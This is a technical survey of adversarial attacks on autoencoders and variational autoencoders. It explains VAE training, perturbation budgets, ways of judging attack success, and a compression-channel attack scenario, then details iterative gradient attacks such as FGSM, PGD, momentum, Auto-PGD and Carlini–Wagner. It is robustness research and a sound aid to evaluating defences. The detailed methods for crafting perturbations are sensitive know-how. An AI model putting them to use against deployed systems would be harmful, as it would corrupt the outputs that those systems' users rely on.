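# Adversarial Attacks on Autoencoders and Latent Representations by Iterative Gradient Methods

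## Autoencoders, latent codes and adversarial inputs

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Because the list is much shorter than the input, an autoencoder can be used to compress data, and it can also clean up noisy images or generate new ones. An adversarial attack on an autoencoder is a small, deliberate change to the input that makes the network rebuild something else. Researchers first developed such attacks against classifiers, the networks that assign a label to an input, and began to use them against autoencoders in 2016. The attacker usually computes the gradient, which measures how the network's output responds to each pixel, then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that does the most harm, and repeats.

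Take a handwritten seven from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of digits. The image has 28 rows and 28 columns, so it amounts to 784 pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns those 784 values into a much shorter vector, the latent code. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, used codes of 50 numbers for MNIST digits, while Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, made do with 20. The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into 784 pixel values. Its output is the reconstruction. With $x$ for the image, $z$ for the code and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction:

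$$z = f_{\text{enc}}(x), \qquad \hat{x} = f_{\text{dec}}(z)$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together until the reconstructions resemble the inputs. For a plain autoencoder, the training loss can simply be the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Nothing in the training specifies what the 50 numbers in the code should mean. The rebuilt seven is close to the original but not identical. The decoder receives information about the seven only through the code, which makes the code a convenient place to attack.

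### The variational autoencoder

A plain autoencoder maps the seven to a single point in code space, and its training does not constrain what the decoder produces from the points between codes. Kingma and Welling (2013) proposed the variational autoencoder (VAE), which fills these gaps, in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Most of the literature on attacking autoencoders concerns VAEs.

The encoder of a VAE outputs a probability distribution over codes. In the usual design this is a Gaussian, and the encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate of the code (100 numbers in all for a code of 50). To get an actual code, the network draws random noise $\eta$ from a standard normal distribution and computes

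$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \eta$$

where $\odot$ means coordinate by coordinate. Each draw gives a slightly different code, so the same seven can come back as slightly different sevens. Kingma and Welling wrote the sampling step in this form, known as the reparameterisation trick, because it keeps the randomness in a separate input and leaves $z$ a smooth function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Training needs gradients to flow through that step. So does an attacker who wants to trace the effect of a pixel all the way to the reconstruction.

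Training a VAE means maximising the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image $x$, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to $x$ given the code $z$. The prior $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution over codes that the designer picks in advance, nearly always a standard normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate.

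The expectation on the left is the reconstruction term. We draw a code for the seven, decode it, and check how probable the original seven is under the result. If the pixels are black or white, the decoder outputs a probability of white for each one. If the decoder gives a white pixel 0.9, that pixel adds $\log 0.9$, about −0.1, to the total. If the decoder had given it 0.1, the pixel would have added −2.3, so a confident mistake lowers the total sharply.

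The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior, and it is zero only when the two coincide. For Gaussians it has an exact formula, a sum over the coordinates $j$ of the code:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL term, but if every image gets those values, the coordinate carries no information about any of them. Moving the mean to 2 while keeping the standard deviation at 1 adds 2 to the KL term. Keeping the mean at 0 and shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8. The reconstruction and KL terms therefore conflict, because good reconstruction favours codes with widely separated means and little noise, and both increase the KL term. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes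 the outcome as a representation that stays compatible with a simple prior, which allows the decoder to turn a random draw from the prior into a plausible new image.

The objective is also called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The tutorial *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives it by splitting the log-probability that the model gives to an image into $\mathcal{L}(x)$ plus a second KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the ideal distribution over codes implied by the decoder and prior. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so $\mathcal{L}(x)$ never exceeds the log-probability. The objective rewards good performance on the training images and on codes near theirs, but it has no term for altered inputs.

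### Adversarial inputs, budgets and access

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that for every classifier and image they tested, they could compute a barely visible change that made the classifier mislabel the image. The errors depended on more than the size of the change. On MNIST, computed changes with a standard deviation of around 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly labelled.

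The definition has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted perturbation to a real input to cause a wrong output. For a real input $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$, the adversarial input is $x' = x + \delta$.

"Small" needs a ruler, and attackers mostly use two. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel:

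$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|$$

For the altered MNIST digits from one of their attacks, Kos and colleagues report a mean L2 norm of 2.96. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is a change of about 0.106 per pixel, or roughly a tenth of the range from black to white. The same L2 norm would also allow an attacker to turn eight black pixels fully white and leave the other 776 unchanged. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 would rule out the eight white pixels but allow every pixel to change by 0.1, which gives an L2 norm of 2.8. Perturbations that look very different can therefore have similar L2 norms, and the reported size of an attack is hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used.

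The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm, so $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. Attackers normally also require every pixel of $x'$ to stay within its valid range.

Some attackers set no hard limit on the perturbation and instead penalise its size in the loss they minimise. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss on a chosen wrong label, and Tabacof and colleagues applied the same idea to autoencoders. A weight on the perturbation's size, which Tabacof and colleagues call $C$, sets the trade-off between the two terms. This works well enough when the attacker has a target. When Kos and colleagues used it without one, to push codes as far as possible from the originals, the attack normally failed to produce a reasonable image. They attributed this to the loss being unbounded, because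 the distance between two codes can always grow.

That failure turns on what the attacker is after. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a particular outcome, such as a zero in place of the seven, and steers the code or the reconstruction towards it. An untargeted attacker only wants the result to be wrong. For autoencoders, untargeted attacks typically take the form that *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) gives them: maximise the distance between the clean and the attacked result within a fixed budget. Such a maximum-damage attack on the reconstruction solves

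$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \Delta\big(f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x+\delta)),\; f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x))\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is some measure of distance. Leaving out the decoder gives the same attack on the code.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters, and black-box when the attacker can only observe its outputs. Computing an exact gradient requires white-box access. In both cases the attacker changes only the input, not the trained network.

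### Judging whether an attack worked

Szegedy and colleagues attacked several networks, including a classifier built on top of an autoencoder. They evaluated it, like the others, by counting wrong labels. This measure required the classifier, because an autoencoder alone does not output labels.

An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails. A targeted attack succeeds when the target class gets the highest probability, and an untargeted one succeeds when some wrong class overtakes the right one. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, point out that attackers routinely use this criterion, for instance by optimising the perturbation only until the label flips. A reconstruction provides no such stopping point because its 784 values vary continuously, and a slight change to one pixel of the seven will generally shift all of them a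 little. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, add that a VAE samples its code, so reconstructions of the same image differ even without an attack. Their formal criterion is therefore whether the reconstruction will more likely than not stay within a chosen distance of the clean one.

Tabacof and colleagues hoped to find a threshold of distortion at which the autoencoder would suddenly reconstruct the seven as a zero. They attacked 25 pairs of original and target images, each with 100 different values of the weight $C$, on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They found no such threshold; each step closer to the target required a roughly proportional amount of extra distortion, until the code essentially matched the target's code and the curve flattened.

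They then ran the same protocol on classifiers, where the probability of the wrong class did jump. But when they undid the final step, which converts a classifier's raw scores into probabilities, the jump disappeared and the steady trade-off returned. The networks were small and the images simple, so the result may not hold more generally. Still, it suggests that this final step causes much of the sharp line between success and failure in classifiers, and that the lack of such a line in autoencoders is not so unusual.

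Evaluating an attack on an autoencoder requires measuring how much the attacker changed the input and how much the output changed as a result. Neither measurement is enough on its own. With no limit on distortion, an attacker could paint a zero over an image of a seven, and the autoencoder would reconstruct the zero.

Tabacof and colleagues plot the two distances against each other. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues named these graphs distortion–distortion plots and explain their scales. On the input axis, 1 is the distance between the original image and the target image, where the attacker has in effect replaced the original with the target. On the output axis, the attacker's worst case is the reconstruction of the unaltered original. The best case is the distance between the target and its own reconstruction, since the attacker can hardly expect a closer copy than the autoencoder makes from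 the target itself. The closer the area under the curve is to 1, the better the model resisted. To deal with sampling noise, they averaged 128 attempts for every point.

Kos and colleagues instead reintroduced labels. They trained a classifier on the latent codes and used it to decide which digit a reconstruction showed, which gives a success rate that is easy to interpret. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues object that this requires labelled data, and that it tests whether the output belongs to the target's class, not whether it looks like the target image. Both objections seem fair, but certain attackers only need a seven to be reconstructed as any zero, and this success rate measures that.

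### The sender and the receiver

Kos and colleagues motivate attacks on autoencoders with a compression scenario. A sender and a receiver hold copies of the same VAE so that they can share pictures over a network using less bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes.

The attacker cannot alter the data in transit but has a copy of the VAE, which makes the attack white-box. The attacker knows that the sender likes to share pictures of kittens, so they post a perturbed picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender sees a kitten, encodes the picture and sends the code. The receiver's decoder then produces an image the attacker chose, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues describe a version in which the sender encodes one contract and the receiver decodes a different one.

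The central step works, at least on MNIST. In one of three attacks they tried, Kos and colleagues took the first 100 nonzero digits in their validation set and altered each so that its code would match the code of a zero. The decoder reconstructed almost all of them as zeros. The model was a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with an extra network that judges its images, and they decoded the mean of each code without sampling (adding the sampling back made little visible difference on most examples). As a control, they added random noise as strong as the perturbations from another of their attacks, and the reconstructions did not change in any significant way.

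The sender in this scenario also has the decoder, so they could decode the latent code before sending it and notice that the kitten is gone. The attack therefore depends on nobody checking the reconstruction until it is too late, which is more plausible when no person is involved. Kos and colleagues mention a surveillance system that stores its video as latent codes and analyses it later. The same machine would encode the video and later decode it, and the analysis would run on whatever the attacker had made the decoder produce.

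## How iterative sign-gradient attacks work

To alter an image, an attacker must decide whether to make each pixel lighter or darker, and by how much. The sign of the loss gradient gives the direction. Under an L-infinity budget, which limits the change to any one pixel, the best choice to a first approximation is to change every pixel by the full amount allowed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) turned this rule into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Later iterative attacks repeat it in smaller steps. The paper applied FGSM to classifiers, but the method needs only a loss with a gradient, so an attacker can also compute the loss on a latent code or a reconstruction.

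### A single signed step

Let $J(x)$ be the loss that the attacker wants to raise. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. The gradient $g$ has one entry per pixel, which measures how fast $J$ rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + g \cdot \delta = J(x) + \sum_j g_j \delta_j$$

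The attacker has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $|\delta_j|$ at or below $\epsilon$. Since the L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, changing one pixel leaves the allowance for the others untouched, and the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The term $g_j \delta_j$ is largest when $\delta_j$ has the same sign as $g_j$ and uses the whole allowance, which makes it $\epsilon |g_j|$. Hence

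$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_j |g_j| = \epsilon \|g\|_1$$

where $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ has 1 for each positive entry of $g$, −1 for each negative entry and 0 for each zero. The sum of absolute values, $\|g\|_1$, is the L1 norm of the gradient.

Suppose an input has only three pixels, with gradient $g = (0.3, -0.02, 0.1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The best perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, which raises the loss by about $0.03 + 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.042$. Changing each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry, with the largest change still 0.1, gives $(0.1, -0.007, 0.033)$. This raises the loss by only about 0.033, because the second and third pixels change by much less than $\epsilon$ allows.

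The signs give the best step only under an L-infinity budget. Under an L2 budget, a bigger change to one pixel leaves less for the others, and the best step follows the gradient, $\delta = \epsilon \, g / \|g\|_2$. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) calls this rule the fast gradient method. The signed perturbation in the example has an L2 norm of 0.173. A step of the same L2 length along the gradient would gain 0.055 instead of 0.042, but it would change the first pixel by 0.164, well over the L-infinity limit.

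Goodfellow and colleagues used the formula to explain why tiny changes to an input can have large effects. In a linear model, the gradient is the vector of weights. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the signed step raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.01$, this gain is 0.784 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the gain would be about 151, even though no value changes by more than 0.1. This assumes that $m$ stays the same. If the gradient entries get smaller as the input gets larger, the gain grows more slowly or not at all.

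Random noise of the same strength has much less effect. If every pixel moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the terms of the sum mostly cancel. The gain is zero on average, and its typical size is $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. For 784 gradient entries of equal size, that is 1/28 of the gain from the signed step. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they added random noise to MNIST digits.

(Anyone who looks up the formula should be careful with two misprints. Goodfellow and colleagues give the perturbation in their linear example as $\mathrm{sign}(w)$, without the $\epsilon$ that their stated gain requires; *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restores it. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software library of attacks, has the $\epsilon$ in its equation for FGSM but leaves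 out the sign.)

For logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, the signed step is the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens, and a signed step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deeper networks, the step only approximates the most damaging perturbation, but a step with the same $\epsilon$ still made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

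They took this success as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. Later measurements are mixed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the network's raw score for the target class rose mostly linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines the separate linear pieces that make up certain networks. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the networks were significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Both results can hold if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. Still, the gradient at the clean image becomes a less reliable guide as the attacker moves away from that image, which is a good reason to recompute the gradient along the way.

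### Repeating the step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single large step with many small ones and called the result the basic iterative method. With a step size $\alpha$, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, $x_0 = x$, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image $x_t$.
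3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip the result. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to that limit, and if it is outside the valid range, move it back to the nearest valid value.
5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps, $T$, is complete. Return the last image, or the one with the highest loss so far.

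In one line,

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t))\big)$$

Suppose three pixels have values 0.05, 0.50 and 0.98, the budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.04. The budget and the valid range of 0 to 1 restrict the first pixel to between 0 and 0.15, the second to between 0.40 and 0.60, and the third to between 0.88 and 1. If the gradient is negative for the first pixel and positive for the other two, one step gives 0.01, 0.54 and 1.02, and clipping brings the last value back to 1. A second step with the same signs gives 0, 0.58 and 1 after clipping. If the gradient for the middle pixel is then negative, the third step returns that pixel to 0.54. A single step of 0.1 would have left it at 0.60, which might not help the attack.

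The clipping is a projection, meaning it replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside. An L-infinity budget allows a box, so clipping each pixel separately finds the nearest point. An L2 budget allows a ball, and the attacker projects onto it by shrinking the whole perturbation until its L2 norm equals $\epsilon$.

Kurakin and colleagues worked with pixel values from 0 to 255 and changed each pixel by 1 per step. For a budget of $\epsilon$, they ran $\min(\epsilon + 4, 1.25\epsilon)$ steps. A budget of 16 therefore gave 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget. They tested the attacks on a classifier, Inception v3, using all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The single-step attack roughly halved the accuracy at a budget of 2, but the accuracy then stayed about the same until the budget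 reached 32. For budgets below 48, the iterative attack fooled the classifier more often and damaged the picture less.

The difference is larger for targeted attacks. Here the attacker computes the loss for the outcome they want and tries to lower it, so the plus sign in the update becomes a minus:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{target}}(x_t))\big)$$

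Kurakin and colleagues used this version to push each image towards the class the network rated least likely, for instance from a dog to an aeroplane. Against an autoencoder, $J_{\text{target}}$ could be the distance to a chosen code or reconstruction, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same. A single step can quite easily push an image out of its class, but seldom into a particular other one. Carlini and Wagner tried targeted attacks with randomly chosen classes on ImageNet and searched for the smallest budget that worked for each image. The single step reached its target for 2% of the images at any budget, while the iterative attack did so for 99%.

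### Random starts, momentum and changing step sizes

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it standard to start from a random point in the box. This version is called projected gradient descent (PGD), even when it maximizes its objective. An attacker with enough time can run it from several random points and keep the best result.

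Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses were very close together, with no extreme outliers, but the end points were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to each other as seen from the original image. The box therefore seems to contain many different perturbations of nearly equal strength. The researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would find much better ones than PGD does.

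For autoencoders, the random start can be essential. At the original image, a maximum-damage attack's distance from the clean result is zero, its minimum, so the gradient of the squared distance is also zero. The sign of zero is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves, leaving aside any sampling noise in a VAE. Any small random displacement fixes this.

A random start makes clipping to the budget unavoidable. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that an attacker who starts at the original image and sets $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ can skip clipping, because $T$ steps of that size never add up to more than $\epsilon$. However, a pixel then reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. A single step in the wrong direction leaves it $2\epsilon/T$ short. PGD attackers generally choose larger steps and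 clip whatever exceeds the budget.

Dong and colleagues added momentum. Their attack adds up the gradients over all steps so far and takes the sign of the total:

$$G_{t+1} = \mu G_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(G_{t+1})$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to each step, and $\mu = 0$ gives the basic iterative method. The method divides each gradient by its L1 norm because gradient sizes vary between steps, and a few large gradients would otherwise dominate the total. Suppose the normalised gradient of a pixel alternates between 0.3 and −0.1. Plain signed steps move the pixel up and down by the same amount, so it makes no lasting progress. With $\mu = 1$, the totals are 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, all positive, so the pixel's value keeps rising.

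Momentum matters most when an attacker cannot access the model and must compute the perturbation on a substitute. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with full access, and the iterative attack succeeded on 100% of the images both with and without momentum. When they tested the perturbed images on a different classifier, Inception v4, the success rate was 22.8% without momentum and 48.8% with it, compared with 28.2% for a single-step attack. They argue that plain iteration transfers poorly because it fits the perturbation too closely to one model.

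Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and fed photographs of them to a classifier. Wiyatno and colleagues report that images from the single-step attack still fooled the classifier most often, and images from the iterative least-likely-class attack least often. An attacker who posts a picture and cannot control how the website compresses it may therefore do better with the single-step attack.

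With PGD, the attacker still has to choose a step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argue that a fixed step size is a poor choice because it does not guarantee convergence even on simple convex problems, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the box, and adjusts it during the run. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it kept the step size at the last checkpoint and has found no higher loss since. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far. It also uses a form of momentum, in which each move covers three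 quarters of the distance to the newly computed point and adds a quarter of the previous move.

### What more steps and restarts achieve

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on adversarial images to make it robust, then attacked it with PGD, using a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01. The last column of the table gives the accuracy after each attack, compared with 98.8% without one. The number of gradient computations is the number of steps times the number of runs.

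| Attack | Steps | Runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The strongest attack used 50 times as many gradients as the 40-step run and lowered the accuracy by another 3.9 percentage points. That drop is small for so much extra computation, but it matters when the accuracy is reported as a measure of robustness, because any attack gives only an upper limit on the accuracy that a better attack would leave. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of a network with the same architecture and ordinary training from 99.2% to 6.4%. Weak attacks can therefore show that an undefended model is vulnerable, but they are a poor basis for comparing models that resist attack.

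The effect of a given number of steps also depends on the step size. With steps of 0.01, a pixel needs 30 steps to move by the full budget of 0.3, and 10 steps take it at most a third of the way. A signed step of $2\epsilon$ moves a pixel from anywhere in its range to one end of it, so an attack with this step size only visits the corners of the box. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from $\epsilon/100$ to $2\epsilon$, on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers (CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs). Each version levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached. They conclude that it is misleading to judge an attack by its number of iterations.

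Adaptive steps improve the attack modestly. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for PGD with momentum and a step of $\epsilon/4$, which was most often the strongest of the six. When they kept this version of PGD but replaced the cross-entropy with the gap between the raw scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class, the average fell to 50.42%. In this comparison, the choice of loss mattered about five times as much as the choice of step size. This is relevant to autoencoders because the attacker has to choose a loss without any class scores.

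### Looking for the smallest perturbation

A signed attack fixes the budget and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner go the other way and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves a given result. Their L2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; 0\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $t$ is the target class. The function $f$ is positive while some other class is ahead of the target, and it becomes zero as soon as the target catches up. From then on, only the size of the perturbation is left to minimise. The weight $c$ multiplies the attack loss, whereas the $C$ of Tabacof and colleagues multiplies the size of the perturbation, so a large $c$ favours success and a large $C$ favours subtlety.

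To choose $c$, Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest value that still gives a successful attack. In the experiments in which they compared different loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search for each attack with 10,000 steps in each round, up to 200,000 gradients per image. They also avoid clipping, because it moves the image without the optimiser's momentum taking account of the move. Instead they write each pixel as

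$$x'_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_j) + 1\right)$$

and optimise $w_j$, which can take any value while $x'_j$ stays between 0 and 1.

The effort reduced L2 distortion. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target class for each image, the average perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that also looks for small L2 changes. Signed steps are badly suited to keeping the L2 norm small because they change every pixel by the same amount, however little it contributes. In the three-pixel example, the second pixel supplies less than 5% of the gain but accounts for a third of the squared L2 norm.

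An L-infinity penalty is hard to optimise because the norm depends only on the largest change, so the penalty pushes back one pixel and leaves the others free to grow. Carlini and Wagner found that the optimisation then alternates between two pixels, with first one and then the other having the largest change. They instead penalised every change above a threshold and gradually lowered the threshold. For random targets on MNIST, their attack needed an average L-infinity change of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the iterative signed attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.013 and 0.014, and with the easiest targets the signed attack needed a slightly smaller change than theirs. Both attacks succeeded every time, but Carlini and Wagner's took about ten times as long.

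The search for $c$ also relies on a clear test of success, so it suits a classifier better than an autoencoder.

### Signed steps and Adam

Carlini and Wagner ran their attack with Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014) designed for training neural networks. Adam found perturbations as good as those from ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, but much faster. Its first update is almost the same as that of a signed attack.

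Adam keeps two running averages for every coordinate, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$. With hats for the corrected values, the coordinate then moves by

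$$\alpha \, \frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \xi}$$

upwards if the aim is to raise the loss and downwards if the aim is to lower it. The default values are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and $\xi = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. (Kingma and Ba write $\epsilon$ for this constant, which has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)

At the first step, $m_1 = 0.1 g_1$, and dividing by $1 - 0.9$ gives back $g_1$. In the same way $\hat{v}_1 = g_1^2$. The update is therefore

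$$\alpha \, \frac{g_1}{|g_1| + \xi} \approx \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g_1)$$

For the gradient $(0.3, -0.02, 0.1)$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, Adam's first step is $(0.01, -0.01, 0.01)$ to six decimal places, the same step a sign-gradient attack would take.

The overall scale of the gradient has almost no effect on signed steps or Adam. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies every gradient entry by 1,000 but leaves the signs unchanged. In Adam's update, the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels except for the effect of the tiny $\xi$. This helps an attacker because the scale of a loss is often arbitrary. For example, averaging the squared error over the 784 pixels of a digit image instead of summing it divides the gradient by 784. An attacker using plain gradient steps would then need a new step size, but one using signed steps or Adam could keep the old one.

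For a gradient entry of $10^{-10}$, the signed attack still takes a full step, while Adam takes about 1% of one because $\xi$ is the larger number in the denominator. If the computer rounds the entry to zero, neither method moves the pixel. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier for which nearly all entries were rounded to zero, and PGD became effective once they divided the network's raw scores by a constant. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives how to scale the cross-entropy loss so that rounding distorts the gradient as little as possible. Signed steps may be especially sensitive to rounding errors, because flipping the sign of a tiny entry reverses a full step.

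Adam and the signed attack take different steps after the first update. Suppose the gradient of a pixel is 0.1 at the first step and −0.1 at the second, as happens when the pixel has passed its best value. The signed attack takes a full step back. Adam's average of the gradient is close to zero, but its average of the squared gradient is unchanged, so the pixel moves by only about 5% of $\alpha$. Kingma and Ba describe this as a form of automatic annealing, since the steps get shorter near an optimum without a schedule.

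### When signs help and when they hurt

If the loss is highest when a pixel has changed by 0.03 and the attacker uses signed steps of 0.02, the change goes from 0 to 0.02, then to 0.04, back to 0.02, and so on until the attack ends. It never gets closer than 0.01 to the best value. A plain gradient step would shrink near the peak because the gradient shrinks there, but taking the sign discards the gradient's magnitude.

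*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) links this behaviour to the convergence failures of sign-based attacks. It notes that attackers usually hold the step size constant at $\epsilon/T$, and that momentum smooths out fluctuations in individual gradients but doesn't shorten the steps. It proposes shortening the steps as the attack proceeds, as Auto-PGD already does in a different way. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* notes that FGSM and its iterative version differ from ordinary projected gradient steps only in their use of the sign function, and proposes scaling the update with a matrix built from momentum instead. Both papers study attacks that transfer between classifiers, so it is unclear how much their methods would help an attacker with full access to an autoencoder.

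Constant steps are not a problem when the best value for a pixel lies at the edge of its range, because clipping holds the pixel there once it reaches the edge. This should be common in maximum-damage attacks with a small budget, where the loss tends to keep rising all the way to the edge. In a targeted attack on a code, the loss reaches its minimum when the codes match, which can happen anywhere in the box, so the case for shrinking steps or using Adam is stronger.

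A more mundane reason for using signs, given by Mądry and colleagues, is that they make the step size easier to choose. A signed step of 0.01 changes every pixel by 0.01 (clipping aside), whatever the network or the loss, so the attacker can set the step size from the budget and the number of steps alone. In 2026, *The Power of Decaying Steps* still describes sign-based optimisers as the dominant approach.

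Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, for testing defended classifiers. It consists of two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, another white-box attack, and a black-box attack that needs no gradients and so works even when they are useless. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and they do not claim that surviving it proves a model robust.

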